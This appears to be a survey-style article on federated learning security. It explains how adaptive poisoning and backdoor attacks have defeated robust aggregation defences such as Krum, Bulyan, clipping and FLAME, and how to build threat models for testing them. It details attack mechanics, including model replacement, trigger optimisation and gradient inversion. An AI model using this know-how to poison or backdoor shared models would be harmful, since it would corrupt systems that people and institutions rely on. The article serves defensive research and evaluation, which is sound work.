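# Adaptive attacks and defences in federated learning: why defences keep being broken, and how to test one

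## Federated learning, poisoning and robust aggregation

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many people or institutions hold separately, without gathering it in one place. Each participant, or client, trains on its own data and sends a central server only the resulting changes to the model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because the data from what people type and photograph is private, large and often already labelled by the user's next action.

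The server never sees the clients' data, so it cannot check whether an update came from honest training. An attacker who controls some clients can use them to damage the shared model. Since 2017 researchers have proposed rules for combining updates so that a dishonest minority can do little harm, and other researchers have responded with attacks designed to satisfy those rules while still damaging the model. Judging a defence therefore starts with understanding what the server computes from the updates and how a dishonest update can change the result.

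### Phones and institutions

The survey *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings. Cross-device training draws on a population of a million to ten billion phones or similar devices. The server selects between 50 and 5,000 of them for each round, and training a model takes 500 to 10,000 rounds over one to ten days. Each device will probably take part only once, and the server has no identifier with which to select it again. Cross-silo training involves 2 to 100 organisations, such as hospitals or banks, which have stable identities and normally all take part in every round. A cross-silo server can therefore keep a history of each client's behaviour, which a cross-device server mostly cannot.

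The same survey reports that Google uses federated learning in its Gboard keyboard, in features on Pixel phones and in Android Messages. It also reports that Apple uses cross-device training in iOS 13, for the QuickType keyboard and the voice classifier behind "Hey Siri". For cross-silo training, *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) cites WeBank, which uses it to predict credit risk, and MELLODDY, a drug-discovery project of more than ten pharmaceutical companies.

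### One training round

A model is a long list of numbers called parameters. Training adjusts them to lower the loss, a measure of the model's error on examples. The gradient is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, so a training step moves the parameters the opposite way.

A round begins when the server picks a set of clients $S_t$ and broadcasts the current global model $w_t$ to them. Client $k$ trains a copy on its own $n_k$ examples and arrives at slightly different parameters $w_t^k$. It sends back the difference, $\Delta_k = w_t^k - w_t$, a vector with one entry per parameter. This vector is the client's update. The server then combines the updates by a fixed function, the aggregation rule, and adds the result to the global model. Plain averaging weights each client by its number of examples:

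$$w_{t+1} = w_t + \eta\,\frac{\sum_{k\in S_t} n_k\,\Delta_k}{\sum_{k\in S_t} n_k}$$

where $\eta$ is the server's learning rate, often 1.

McMahan and colleagues describe two algorithms, FedSGD and FedAvg, which differ in how much training the client does each round. In FedSGD the client computes and sends a single gradient, equivalent to one training step. In FedAvg it takes several steps before sending an update. For example, a client with 600 examples, a batch size of 50 and 20 passes through its data takes 240 steps. Uploading was the bottleneck on phones, and FedAvg cut the number of rounds by a factor of 10 to 100. The choice matters when testing a defence because honest clients' updates can differ more after many steps on different data. The sign convention also differs. Papers on FedSGD use gradients, which the server subtracts, while a FedAvg update already points in the direction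 that the client's training moved the model.

### How a client can poison the model

Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved that no weighted sum of the updates tolerates even one dishonest client, and the proof takes one line. Suppose $n$ clients have equal weight and the attacker wants the average to equal some vector $U$. The attacker's client sends

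$$\Delta_n = nU - (\Delta_1 + \dots + \Delta_{n-1})$$

and the honest updates cancel out. Take a single parameter for which four honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3, while the attacker wants an average of −5. The fifth client sends 5 × (−5) − 4 = −29, and the average is (4 − 29)/5 = −5.

This attacker knows what every other client sent. Blanchard and colleagues deliberately assume that knowledge. They model malicious clients as Byzantine, a term from distributed computing for machines that may send anything, and let them collude. A cruder attack needs less knowledge. Late in training the honest updates are small, so an attacker can take a corrupted model $w^*$, multiply its difference from the current global model, $w^* - w_t$, by the number of clients in the round, and send the result. Averaging then divides the difference back down to its original size. *How To Backdoor Federated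 Learning* (2018) uses this technique, called model replacement.

These are model poisoning attacks, in which the attacker writes the update directly. In data poisoning, the attacker changes only the training examples, and ordinary training on them produces a harmful update. The usual method is label flipping. With ten digit classes, for example, an attacker might relabel every 0 as 9 and every 1 as 8. *Upholding Robustness in Federated Learning* (Raj P V, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) also describes clean-label attacks, which alter the inputs but leave the labels correct. Cao and colleagues point out that model poisoning is at least as strong as data poisoning, because an attacker who writes updates can always send the one that poisoned data would have produced. However, model poisoning requires control of what the device sends, whereas data poisoning requires only control of its training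 data.

Attacks also differ in aim. An untargeted attack lowers accuracy on all inputs. A backdoor attack preserves accuracy on ordinary inputs and makes the model err only on those that carry a chosen feature, the trigger. *Can You Really Backdoor Federated Learning?* (Sun, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a keyboard model that suggests a particular restaurant after the phrase "my favorite restaurant is". An operator will notice an untargeted attack when accuracy falls, but a backdoor is harder to find because the operator seldom knows which inputs to test. Sun and colleagues use "targeted" and "backdoor" as synonyms, while *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) counts backdoors as one type of targeted attack.

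### Five rules for limiting a minority

Robust aggregation replaces the average of the updates $g_1,\dots,g_n$ with a function whose output a minority of arbitrary updates can change by only a limited amount. We write $f$ for the largest number of malicious clients the server expects.

Yin, Chen and colleagues (2018), in *Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning*, analyse two rules that handle each parameter separately. The coordinate-wise median takes the median of the $n$ values the clients sent for that parameter. The trimmed mean discards the largest and the smallest fraction $\beta$ of the values and averages the rest, where $\beta$ is below one half and at least the share of malicious clients. If an attacker sends −29 and honest clients send 0.8, 0.9, 1.0 and 1.3, the median is 0.9, and so is the trimmed mean with one value discarded at each end. The honest values average 1.0, so the attacker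 still has some influence, but far less than under plain averaging.

Krum, the rule that Blanchard and colleagues proposed, works on whole vectors and selects one of them. It gives each update a score, the sum of squared distances to its $n-f-2$ nearest neighbours:

$$s(i) = \sum_{j\in N_i} \lVert g_i - g_j\rVert^2, \qquad |N_i| = n-f-2$$

Krum selects the update with the smallest score as the new global update. In the five-client example with $f=1$, it scores each value using its two nearest neighbours. The value 0.9 has the lowest score, 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.02, while −29 scores more than 1,700. Krum uses only near neighbours to stop collusion. If the score covered all the updates, one malicious client could send a very distant update to drag the centre of the whole set away, and a second could send an update exactly at the new centre and be selected. Krum's guarantee requires $2f+2<n$, so at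 most 8 of 20 clients can be malicious.

Implementations of Krum differ, so anyone testing it should say which version they used. *Fixing by Mixing* (2023) defines Krum with $n-f$ nearest neighbours, and many practitioners use MultiKrum, which averages several low-scoring updates. Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) note in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that MultiKrum performs better in practice, although nobody had proved it robust before their paper.

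Norm clipping looks only at an update's length. The server chooses a bound $M$ and shortens any longer update to length $M$ without turning it, then averages:

$$g_i \;\rightarrow\; \frac{g_i}{\max(1,\ \lVert g_i\rVert/M)}$$

With a clipping bound of $M=1.5$, the attacker's −29 becomes −1.5 and the average comes to 0.5, half the honest value. $M$ must be small enough to stop the attack without greatly reducing the model's accuracy. In the handwritten-digit experiments of Sun and colleagues, with one attacker among 30 clients a round, about nine in ten honest updates were shorter than 2, and a bound of 3 stopped the backdoor with almost no loss of ordinary accuracy. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* tested clipping combined with random noise, with 1,000 participants a round, and found that settings strict enough to stop the backdoor also badly reduced the model's accuracy on its main task.

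The remaining rule, FLTrust, gives the server a reference of its own. Cao and colleagues have the operator collect a small clean dataset, of perhaps 100 examples, and compute an update $g_0$ from it each round. Every client's update then receives a trust score, the cosine of its angle to $g_0$, with negative values set to zero. The server rescales all updates to the length of $g_0$ and takes the weighted average:

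$$g = \frac{1}{\sum_j TS_j}\sum_i TS_i\,\frac{\lVert g_0\rVert}{\lVert g_i\rVert}\,g_i, \qquad TS_i = \max(0,\ \cos(g_i,g_0))$$

An update at 60 degrees to the server's has a trust score of 0.5, and one at 90 degrees or more is given zero weight. An attacker gains nothing by sending a longer vector. The rule works only while the clean data is reasonably similar to the clients' data, as Cao and colleagues confirm in their experiments.

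As described here, all of these rules require the server to inspect each update separately. Secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum of the updates, prevents this. Sun and colleagues suggested in 2019 that clients could prove cryptographically that their updates stay within a length bound, but they considered doing so efficiently an open research problem.

### Why differences between clients matter

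All of these rules assume that honest updates resemble one another and that malicious ones stand out by position, length or direction. *Cronus* (2019) states explicitly that Krum needs the benign updates to lie close together. Blanchard and colleagues make the stronger assumption that honest clients draw their data independently from the same distribution. If this holds, any malicious update that Krum selects must lie near honest ones and can do only limited damage.

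Real clients' data do not all come from the same distribution. One person's messages are a poor sample of everyone's, and a children's hospital sees different patients from a veterans' hospital. These differences, and the differences they cause between honest updates, are called heterogeneity. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing*, give an example in which each client holds either +1 or −1, in roughly equal numbers, so the true mean is about 0. Even with no attacker, Krum and the median return +1 or −1, because no honest client is typical of the whole.

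They found the same thing when they trained models to read handwritten digits. In one experiment, all 20 clients were honest, and each digit was rarer in the data than the one before. In another, 5 of the 25 clients ran the paper's mimic attack, in which all five copy a single honest client, so its data counts several times over. The figures are test accuracy in per cent.

| Rule | All honest, similar data | All honest, different data | Mimic attack, similar data | Mimic attack, different data |
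|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.8 | 93.2 | 92.7 |
| Krum | 98.0 | 89.9 | 90.4 | 37.3 |
| Coordinate-wise median | 97.7 | 80.4 | 90.8 | 64.3 |

When clients held different data and there was no attacker, the robust rules learned only the two or three most common digits. Under the mimic attack, which copies an honest client's update, they did worse than the simple averaging they were meant to improve on. No filter can distinguish the copied update from the honest one because the two vectors are identical. The data splits were severe, so the exact figures will not apply to every deployment, but the mechanism does not depend on them. A strict rule excludes honest clients with unusual data, so a server that wants to keep those clients has to loosen the rule, which also makes attacks easier.

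Karimireddy and colleagues propose shuffling the updates, averaging them in small groups of size $s$ and applying the robust rule to the group averages. These averages vary less than single updates do, but one malicious update corrupts its whole group's average, so the share of bad inputs to the rule can rise by a factor of up to $s$.

### Fixed and adaptive attacks

A defence's acceptance region is the set of updates it lets through at full or nearly full weight. A fixed attack does not depend on this region. In sign flipping, for example, the malicious client computes an honest gradient $g$ and sends $-\lambda g$ for some positive $\lambda$, whatever rule the server runs. In *SoK*, a benchmark of attacks and defences, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) judge that rules such as Krum and the median are effective against attacks this simple.

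An adaptive attack is designed against a particular defence. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (2019) describes one for Krum. The attacker estimates which way the model would move without interference, crafts a model displaced in the opposite direction by an amount $\lambda$, and runs a private copy of Krum to find a $\lambda$ at which the rule still selects the crafted model. In the five-client example, Krum chooses 0.9 when the malicious client sends −29. If the client tailors its value to Krum and sends 0.79 instead, Krum chooses 0.8, which is further from the honest average of 1.0, and none of the five values looks odd.

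Whether an attack is adaptive depends on the defence it is used against. Cao and colleagues ran the attack designed for Krum against FLTrust without changing it, so in that test it was a fixed attack. They then built an adaptive attack on FLTrust by putting FLTrust's formula into the same optimisation.

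## Why new defences have provoked new attacks

The adaptive attacks on Krum and FLTrust both start from the rule's formula, because anyone who has the formula can work out which updates the rule accepts. For norm clipping, these updates form a ball of radius $M$. For the trimmed mean, they form a box, because each parameter has its own range of values that survive trimming. For FLTrust, they form a half-space, because it gives some weight to every update at less than 90 degrees to the server's own. An attacker who sends only accepted updates can still push the model slightly in a harmful direction every round.

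Keeping a defence's formula secret gives only limited protection. In *A Learning-Based Attack Framework to Break SOTA Poisoning Defenses in Federated Learning*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2024) tested attackers with different amounts of knowledge against FLAME, a defence that shortens long updates to the median length and then keeps only the largest group of updates that point in similar directions. In one experiment, 10% of the clients tried to plant a backdoor in a model trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of small greyscale pictures of clothing. A fixed attack had an attack success rate of 1%. An attacker who knew both FLAME and the honest updates reached 95%, and one who knew neither reached 77%. The attacker without this knowledge kept the malicious updates about as close to the honest ones as honest updates are to each other, and estimated that distance using clean data held by its own clients.

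### Structural causes and research habits

The server has to commit to a rule before the attacker, who knows that rule, chooses an update. A defence succeeds only if it limits every harmful update that anyone might send, so the attacker needs to find just one that it fails to limit. Defenders keep this disadvantage even when careful testing exposes it.

Heterogeneity makes the defender's position worse, and there is a proof of how much. Karimireddy, He and Jaggi (2020), in *Learning from History for Byzantine Robust Optimization*, consider a server that receives a fraction $\delta$ of malicious updates, while any two honest updates lie at an expected squared distance of at most $\rho^2$. They show that there are sets of honest updates for which every possible rule returns a result $\hat g$ with

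$$\mathbb{E}\,\lVert \hat g - \mu\rVert^2 \;\ge\; \delta\rho^2$$

where $\mu$ is the true mean of the honest updates. If 10% of clients are malicious and honest updates typically lie 2 apart, the squared error is at least 0.4. Adding more clients does not reduce it. The reason is the one behind the mimic attack: the server cannot tell malicious clients from honest ones with unusual data. The bound concerns a single round of aggregation and leaves open how much harm an error of that size does to the finished model. It does mean that no one can shrink the acceptance region to nothing while clients differ.

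Some of the escalation comes from publishing incentives, since researchers can publish both new rules and attacks that break them. Often a single paper breaks the existing rules, proposes a replacement and tests it mainly against attacks that were not designed for it. It is hard to measure how much this incentive contributes, but its effects are easier to see in the test results, which seldom allow a direct comparison. Raj P V and colleagues, surveying the field in 2026, complain that papers differ in their datasets, attack settings, metrics and ways of dividing the data among clients. A defence can then look better than its predecessors because it was tested under easier conditions.

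We can tell the two kinds of cause apart by asking whether a defence's designers could have found the attack from their own formula at the time. If so, better testing would have caught the weakness before publication. If the attack exploits the spread of honest updates, better testing would have led to a more modest claim but not to a safe rule. The four histories below apply this question. Nearly all their experiments date from 2018 to 2024, so the figures show how particular assumptions failed and do not rank current defences.

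### Krum and the square root of the dimension

Krum selects the update with the nearest neighbours, and it measures nearness over the whole vector. Suppose an update has $d$ parameters and the honest clients' values for each one vary independently around the mean with standard deviation $\sigma$. The squared distance between two honest updates is then about $2d\sigma^2$, because $d$ small differences add up. A malicious client now sends the honest average with an extra amount $\gamma$ in one parameter. Its squared distance from an honest update is about $d\sigma^2+\gamma^2$, so it lies no further from the honest clients than they lie from each other as long as

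$$d\sigma^2+\gamma^2 \le 2d\sigma^2, \qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \gamma \le \sigma\sqrt{d}.$$

In a model with a million parameters, the attacker can shift one parameter by a thousand standard deviations. The shift would be obvious to anyone who looked at that parameter alone, but it adds no more to Krum's score than the ordinary differences between honest clients do.

In *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium*, El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and Rouault (2018) built an attack that exploits this gap and used it to ruin models trained on the image datasets MNIST and CIFAR-10. Krum's convergence proof remained correct, but it guarantees only that training settles where the gradient is small. A neural network's loss has many such places, some of which give a useless model, and a large enough push on one parameter can send training towards one of those. The attack disproved the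 assumption that an update close to the others in total distance can do little harm.

They responded with Bulyan, which works in two steps. The server first runs Krum repeatedly, each time moving the selected update into a separate set, until the set holds $n-2f$ updates. Then, for each parameter, it takes the median of the values in the set and averages the $n-4f$ values closest to that median. With 23 clients and $f=5$, the set holds 13 updates, at least 8 of them honest, and the server averages the 3 values nearest the median. Since honest updates form a majority of the set, the median of every parameter lies within the range of honest values, and the server leaves a value shifted by a thousand standard deviations out of the average. El Mhamdi and colleagues prove that the attacker's leeway in each parameter shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt d$ when the overall spread of the honest updates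 is fixed. In the notation above, this leeway is on the order of $\sigma$.

The protection has a price, since Bulyan requires $n\ge 4f+3$. It tolerates 4 malicious clients out of 20, where Krum's guarantee covers 8.

Bulyan also left a gap. Shifting each of a million parameters by half a standard deviation is unremarkable in any one parameter, but it moves the whole vector by $0.5\,\sigma\sqrt d$, or 500 standard deviations. Baruch, Baruch and Goldberg used small shifts of this kind against Krum, the trimmed mean and Bulyan in *A Little Is Enough* (2019). The factor $\sqrt d$ arises because models have many parameters and honest clients differ a little in each. Bulyan prevented an attacker from concentrating the available distance in one parameter, but could not remove that distance. The single-parameter attack, by contrast, needed only Krum's formula, and a test designed around that formula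 could have revealed it in 2017.

### Backdoors and the length of an update

Plain averaging has no protection against model replacement, the 2018 attack in which one client scales up its update until the average becomes the attacker's model. Norm clipping counters this by limiting the length of each update. In 2019, Sun and colleagues tested clipping against an attacker who knows the limit, $M$. While training on the backdoor task, this attacker repeatedly shortens its update to length $M$, a step called projection, so the server's clipping has no effect on the finished update. This is an adaptive attack by the definitions used here, but clipping still worked in several of their experiments, where attackers were few. They concluded that the attack's success depends heavily on the share of malicious clients and on how difficult the backdoor is to learn.

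Wang, Sreenivasan and colleagues replied in *Attack of the Tails: Yes, You Really Can Backdoor Federated Learning* (2020). They kept the projection but changed the data. Their edge-case backdoors use inputs that seldom occur in honest clients' data, such as photographs of Southwest Airlines planes labelled as trucks. Few honest clients hold such pictures, so honest training does little to correct the false label, and a small update is enough to teach it to the model. The attack broke an assumption about the backdoor task. Clipping works well when honest data counteracts the trigger, but an attacker can choose a trigger that honest data does not counteract. This weakness is structural, because rare inputs exist wherever clients' data differ.

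Once an attacker stops taking part, honest updates gradually overwrite the backdoor. The next two attacks dealt with this obstacle, which no one had designed as a defence. *Neurotoxin* (2022), by Zhang, Panda and colleagues, slows the overwriting with a small addition to existing attacks. The attacker identifies the parameters of the global model that changed most in the previous round and leaves them alone. The backdoor goes into parameters that honest training seldom alters by much. Over ten tasks in language and vision, this roughly doubled the time a backdoor lasted.

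*A3FL* (2023), by Zhang, Jia and colleagues, changes how the attacker designs the trigger. Earlier attackers used a fixed pattern or fitted one to their own local model, and these triggers often worked less well on the global model. In A3FL, the attacker trains a private copy of the global model to ignore the trigger, which simulates the worst that later training could do, and then adjusts the trigger until it fools that copy too. The attacker alternates between these two steps and poisons the training data with the resulting trigger. Zhang, Jia and colleagues tested the attack against twelve defences.

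This history is only partly an arms race. Clipping was a response to model replacement, and edge-case backdoors were a response to clipping. But Neurotoxin and A3FL would have been useful to an attacker even if every server still used plain averaging, because they help a backdoor survive honest clients' training. They also made older defence tests out of date, especially tests that ended soon after the attacker left or that used one fixed trigger.

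### Centred clipping and its reference point

All the aggregation rules so far judge each round separately. A malicious client can therefore add the same small bias in every round, hidden within the ordinary noise of honest gradients. The noise averages out over time and the bias accumulates. Karimireddy and colleagues proved that this limits every method whose output stays the same when someone shuffles the clients' gradients within each round, and a method that keeps no record of individual clients has this property. For such a method there are training problems, even with a simple bowl-shaped loss, on which the final error remains at least of the order

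$$\frac{\delta\sigma^2}{\mu}$$

however long training runs. Here $\sigma^2$ is the variance of an honest client's gradient and $\mu$ measures how sharply the loss curves. The median, the trimmed mean, Krum and Bulyan all fall under this result.

Their remedy has two parts. Each client first averages its own gradients over time and sends this average, called its momentum:

$$m_i \;\leftarrow\; \alpha\, g_i + (1-\alpha)\, m_i$$

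With $\alpha=0.1$ the momentum covers roughly the last ten gradients, and the honest noise falls by a factor of ten or more. A bias that repeats every round does not fall, so it becomes easier to limit. The server then applies centred clipping. It takes the previous round's aggregate $v$ as a reference point and shortens only the part of each momentum that lies more than $\tau$ away from it:

$$v_{\text{new}} = v + \frac1n\sum_i (m_i-v)\,\min\!\left(1,\ \frac{\tau}{\lVert m_i-v\rVert}\right)$$

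Centred clipping lets an honest client with unusual data keep some influence, whereas Krum would discard its update. In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 clients, centred clipping with momentum did best in almost every case, and it performed nearly as well as training without attackers when the attacks accumulated over time.

The proof assumes that the same clients are malicious throughout. If the malicious group changes from round to round, the lower bound applies to every algorithm, with or without memory. A hospital consortium can register its members and keep the group fixed. But in a phone fleet, each device takes part perhaps once, so momentum on the device has no earlier gradients to average, and this part of the remedy is largely unavailable.

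Özfatura, Özfatura and colleagues (2022), in *Byzantines can also Learn from History*, found that the defence's weakness is its reference point. Earlier attacks add a small perturbation to the honest clients' current average, while the server clips around the previous aggregate. Suppose the honest average has moved a distance of 3 from the reference point, the attacker adds a perturbation of length 1 at right angles to that movement, and the clipping radius is $\tau=1$. The malicious update lies $\sqrt{10}\approx 3.16$ from the reference point, so the server multiplies the whole difference by 0.32. This shrinks the perturbation to 0.32 and leaves 0.95 of movement in the honest direction, so the attacker's clipped update mostly helps training.

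The new attack removes this advantage by starting from the reference point. The attacker sends $v$ plus a perturbation of length 1, and with $\tau=1$ the server accepts all of it. With $\tau=0.1$ the server shortens the perturbation to 0.1, but all of what remains still pushes in the direction the attacker chose. The attacker can find $v$ easily because the server broadcasts the model every round, and the difference between two consecutive models, divided by the learning rate, is the aggregate. To make the damage accumulate, the attacker chooses a perturbation at right angles to a blend of the previous aggregate and the current honest average. Momentum makes both change slowly, so the perturbation points in nearly the same direction every round. Özfatura and colleagues tested how much this consistency matters by running an older attack against the trimmed mean and flipping the sign of its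 perturbation every round. Training then converged normally.

The attack cut CIFAR-10 accuracy by nearly 35% under centred clipping, with 5 malicious clients out of 25, similar data on every client, and the momentum setting that the defence's designers had recommended. On CIFAR-100, it cut accuracy by 40%. Filtering updates by direction would not have helped, because in several settings the malicious updates were more closely aligned with the reference point than the honest average was. With $\tau=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.1$, their cosine similarity to the reference point was 0.77, compared with 0.2 for the honest average.

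The experiments gave the attacker full knowledge of the other clients' data, which few real attackers have. That knowledge may matter less here than elsewhere, because in the default setting the attacker places the update at the reference point, and the honest average makes up only a tenth of the blend that determines the update's direction. Of the four histories, this is the clearest example of the habit of testing a defence with attacks that weren't designed for it. The centre and radius of the acceptance region appear in the defence's formula, but the original experiments used attacks designed around a different centre.

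Özfatura and colleagues proposed sequential centred clipping as a defence against their own attack. The server sorts clients by how closely they agree with the reference point, forms small mixed groups and clips the groups one after another, moving the reference point each time. An attacker can therefore no longer predict which reference point will apply. In the main experiments this defence largely neutralised the new attack. But the attack still aimed at the old, fixed reference point, so these results don't show how the defence would perform against an attack designed for moving ones.

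Yang and colleagues later treated clipping and filtering rules as one family. Their attacker starts from a poisoned update and moves it towards an honest one just far enough to meet the rule's condition. For an untargeted attack, the attacker instead pushes an honest update away until it reaches the rule's limit. They describe centred clipping as clipping around zero, without its reference point, so their results apply most directly to ordinary norm clipping. With a clipping bound of 10 and 10% malicious clients, accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 66% to 11%, or to 14% when the attacker did not know the honest updates.

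Their results also show why the defender could not just tighten the bound. With a bound of 0.1, a hundred times stricter, accuracy on Fashion-MNIST without an attack fell from 84% to 81%, and no tested attack brought it below 73% with up to 20% malicious clients. On CIFAR-10, the same bound stopped the model from learning, and accuracy was 12% even when every client was honest.

### A similar sequence in privacy

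In privacy attacks the honest updates are the target. An attacker, who may be the server itself, tries to learn about a client's data from what the client sends. Gradient inversion reconstructs the training examples. As Zhu, Liu and Han described in *Deep Leakage from Gradients* (2019), the attacker starts with a random image $x$, computes the gradient it would produce and adjusts the image until that gradient matches the observed one, $g$:

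$$\min_x \ \lVert \nabla_w L(x) - g\rVert^2$$

Three defences soon disturbed this match and made the standard reconstruction fail. Soteria altered the gradient of one layer of the network, a second method trained on images transformed to make them hard to recover, and PRECODE inserted a layer with random noise.

Balunović, Dimitrov and colleagues (2022), in *Bayesian Framework for Gradient Leakage*, asked what the best possible attacker would do. Such an attacker looks for the image with the highest probability given the gradient, and by Bayes' rule

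$$p(x\mid g)\ \propto\ p(g\mid x)\,p(x).$$

The term $p(x)$ describes what natural images look like, and $p(g\mid x)$ describes what the client sends when it holds image $x$. A defence changes $p(g\mid x)$, and once the defence is public the attacker can put the changed version into the formula. Against Soteria, the attacker can simply leave out the altered layer and match the gradients of all the others. Balunović and colleagues built a stronger attack for each of the three defences and recovered recognisable images, especially early in training. Each defence's designers had assumed that the attacker would keep using the reconstruction method it disrupted. The step against Soteria follows directly from knowing which layer it protects, so its designers could have tried it first.

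Membership inference attacks try only to determine whether a particular record was in a client's training data. *United We Defend* (Bai, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier attacks used a single update, while newer ones track how the loss on a record changes over many rounds. Existing defences mostly protect the final model or add noise each round, and neither approach stops the newer attacks without an unacceptable loss of accuracy.

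Bai and colleagues also found that a defence can expose the clients that use it. When only some clients defend themselves, their training records become harder to distinguish from records outside the system, but easier to distinguish from the records of undefended clients, which the model still learns normally. In their proposed defence, CoFedMID, the defended clients divide the classes of data among themselves so that each record appears less often in training, bring back the most useful records, and add noise that cancels out when the group's updates are combined. On three datasets, CoFedMID greatly weakened seven attacks that track the model over time, with a small loss of accuracy.

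### Where escalation stalled

Some defences held because the attacker was weak. Yang and colleagues tested a rule that combines momentum with a search for the $n-f$ clients whose updates lie closest together. With 5% or 10% malicious clients on Fashion-MNIST, every version of their backdoor attack had a success rate of about 1%, even when the attacker knew the rule and the honest updates. With 20%, the best version reached 99%. The task also mattered, since the same attack reached 67% on CIFAR-10 with 10% malicious clients. Even 5% would be a great many devices in a fleet of millions, so for some deployments the results with the fewest malicious clients are the relevant ones.

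Complex attacks sometimes did little damage, or less than a simple one. On Fashion-MNIST with similar clients, the attack on the reference point lowered accuracy under centred clipping by only 5% to 7%. On MNIST with dissimilar clients, the rules that Özfatura and colleagues tested with momentum converged normally under attack, except for centred clipping with $\tau=0.1$ and $\alpha=0.01$, which fell short of the other rules even with no attacker. In one of their settings, which used the trimmed mean with momentum on dissimilar Fashion-MNIST data, label flipping did the most damage, although it requires no knowledge of other clients and no control over the update itself. Testing a defence against only the most elaborate attack, or on an easy dataset, can therefore make it look stronger than it is.

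The table is ordered by the year of each defence. The last two rows record tests that the defences passed in their authors' own experiments.

| Year | Defence | Assumption | Attack that removed it, or latest test described here |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | Krum | An update close to the others can do little harm | One large change in a single parameter, El Mhamdi and colleagues, 2018 |
| 2018 | Bulyan | Limiting each parameter in each round is enough | Small changes in every parameter, *A Little Is Enough*, 2019 |
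| 2019 | Norm clipping | A short update cannot plant a backdoor when attackers are few | Rare inputs with projected training, *Attack of the Tails*, 2020 |
| 2019 | Norm clipping followed by honest training | The backdoor fades after the attacker leaves | Seldom-changed parameters, *Neurotoxin*, 2022; optimised triggers, *A3FL*, 2023 |
| 2020 | Centred clipping with momentum | The attacker works around the current honest average | Perturbation placed at the reference point, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022 |
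| 2021 | Soteria (privacy) | The attacker tries to match every layer's gradient | Reconstruction without the protected layer, Balunović and colleagues, 2022 |
| 2022 | FLAME | Malicious updates differ in length or direction | Updates moved to just inside the honest spread, Yang and colleagues, 2024 |
| 2022 | Sequential centred clipping | The attacker cannot predict the reference point | Largely neutralised the attack on the fixed reference point, Özfatura and colleagues, 2022 |
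| 2026 | CoFedMID (privacy) | Defended clients cooperate honestly and limit what the model memorises | Weakened seven membership inference attacks, Bai and colleagues, 2026 |

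## Choosing the attacker to test against

Small changes to the attacker can change whether a defence works. Raising the share of malicious clients from 10% to 20% defeated the momentum-based rule that Yang and colleagues tested on Fashion-MNIST. Testers therefore need to fix a threat model, which states what the attacker wants, knows and can do, before they build an attack.

### What the threat model has to fix

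The attacker's goal determines what counts as damage. An untargeted attacker can succeed by lowering accuracy slightly. Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues (2021) point out in *Back to the Drawing Board* that a service that could have reached 85% accuracy may end up at 78% to 82% without anyone noticing, because the operator has no undisturbed model to compare it with. A test that only checks for collapse would miss this attack. For a backdoor, the goal includes the choice of trigger and how long the backdoor must last after the attacker leaves.

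The share of malicious clients can refer to the whole population or to the clients in one round. In cross-device training the server draws clients at random, so the number of malicious ones varies from round to round. Many experiments fix that number instead. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild*, object that this gives the attacker too much power. They calculate that if the server draws 10 of 100 clients, an attacker must control 71 of the 100 to have a 99% chance of getting at least four into the round. They also calculate that a given client has only a 1 in 100,000 chance of being drawn in five consecutive rounds. But an attacker who controls 10 of the 100 clients has at least one in about two thirds of rounds, and in five consecutive rounds about 13% of the time.

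Fixing the number of malicious clients per round can also favour the defence. Suppose 20% of a large population is malicious and the server draws 10 clients per round and runs Krum. With 10 clients, Krum's guarantee covers at most 3 malicious ones. A test with exactly two malicious clients in every round never exceeds that limit, but with random draws about 12% of rounds contain four or more. Testers should simulate the server's actual sampling and report both the malicious share of the population and the number of clients drawn per round.

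Collusion is easy once one person controls all the malicious devices. Shejwalkar and colleagues let these devices exchange data and updates, which gives the attacker a better estimate of what honest clients are sending. Colluders can also divide up the work, as in the distributed backdoor attack that Chen and colleagues include in their tests. Each malicious client trains on one fragment of the trigger, and the fragments combine in the global model. Testing clients that act separately makes sense mainly when the threat is faulty devices or unconnected attackers.

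The attacker's knowledge covers the global model, the honest updates and the rule. A phone may use one model for predictions and train another, in which case querying the app reveals nothing about the model in training. An attacker who controls the training software sees the global model whenever the server selects one of the malicious clients. Seeing the current round's honest updates is much harder. Chen and colleagues consider it impractical, because the malicious client would have to wait for the slowest honest one and might miss the deadline for its own update. Attackers usually train honestly on the malicious clients' own data instead and treat the results as a sample of honest updates. The attacker should also know the rule's parameters, such as the clipping bound, since an attacker who has to guess the bound may send a shorter update than the rule permits or a longer one that the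 server clips.

The last choice is whether the attacker can write updates directly or only change the training data. Ordinary training limits what false data can do. Shejwalkar and colleagues give the example of the function $\max(x,y)$, whose gradient with respect to either input is always 0 or 1. No training example can make that gradient 50, but an attacker who writes the update can send any number.

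### Three meanings of "adaptive"

In *Avoid Adversarial Adaption in Federated Learning by Multi-Metric Investigations*, Krauß and Dmitrienko (2023) found that most of the defence papers they examined included an adaptive attacker, but defined "adaptive" so differently that nobody could compare the results.

The oldest version adds one penalty to the training loss. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* calls its form of this constrain-and-scale, because the attacker also lengthens the finished update. Krauß and Dmitrienko write the loss as

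$$L = \alpha\,L_{\text{task}} + (1-\alpha)\,L_{\text{adapt}}$$

where $L_{\text{task}}$ is low when the model performs well on both ordinary inputs and the backdoor, and $L_{\text{adapt}}$ is low when the update looks normal by the measure the defence uses. If a server rejects updates that lie far from the global model, the attacker can use that distance as $L_{\text{adapt}}$. Lowering $\alpha$ makes the update harder to detect but usually weakens the backdoor.

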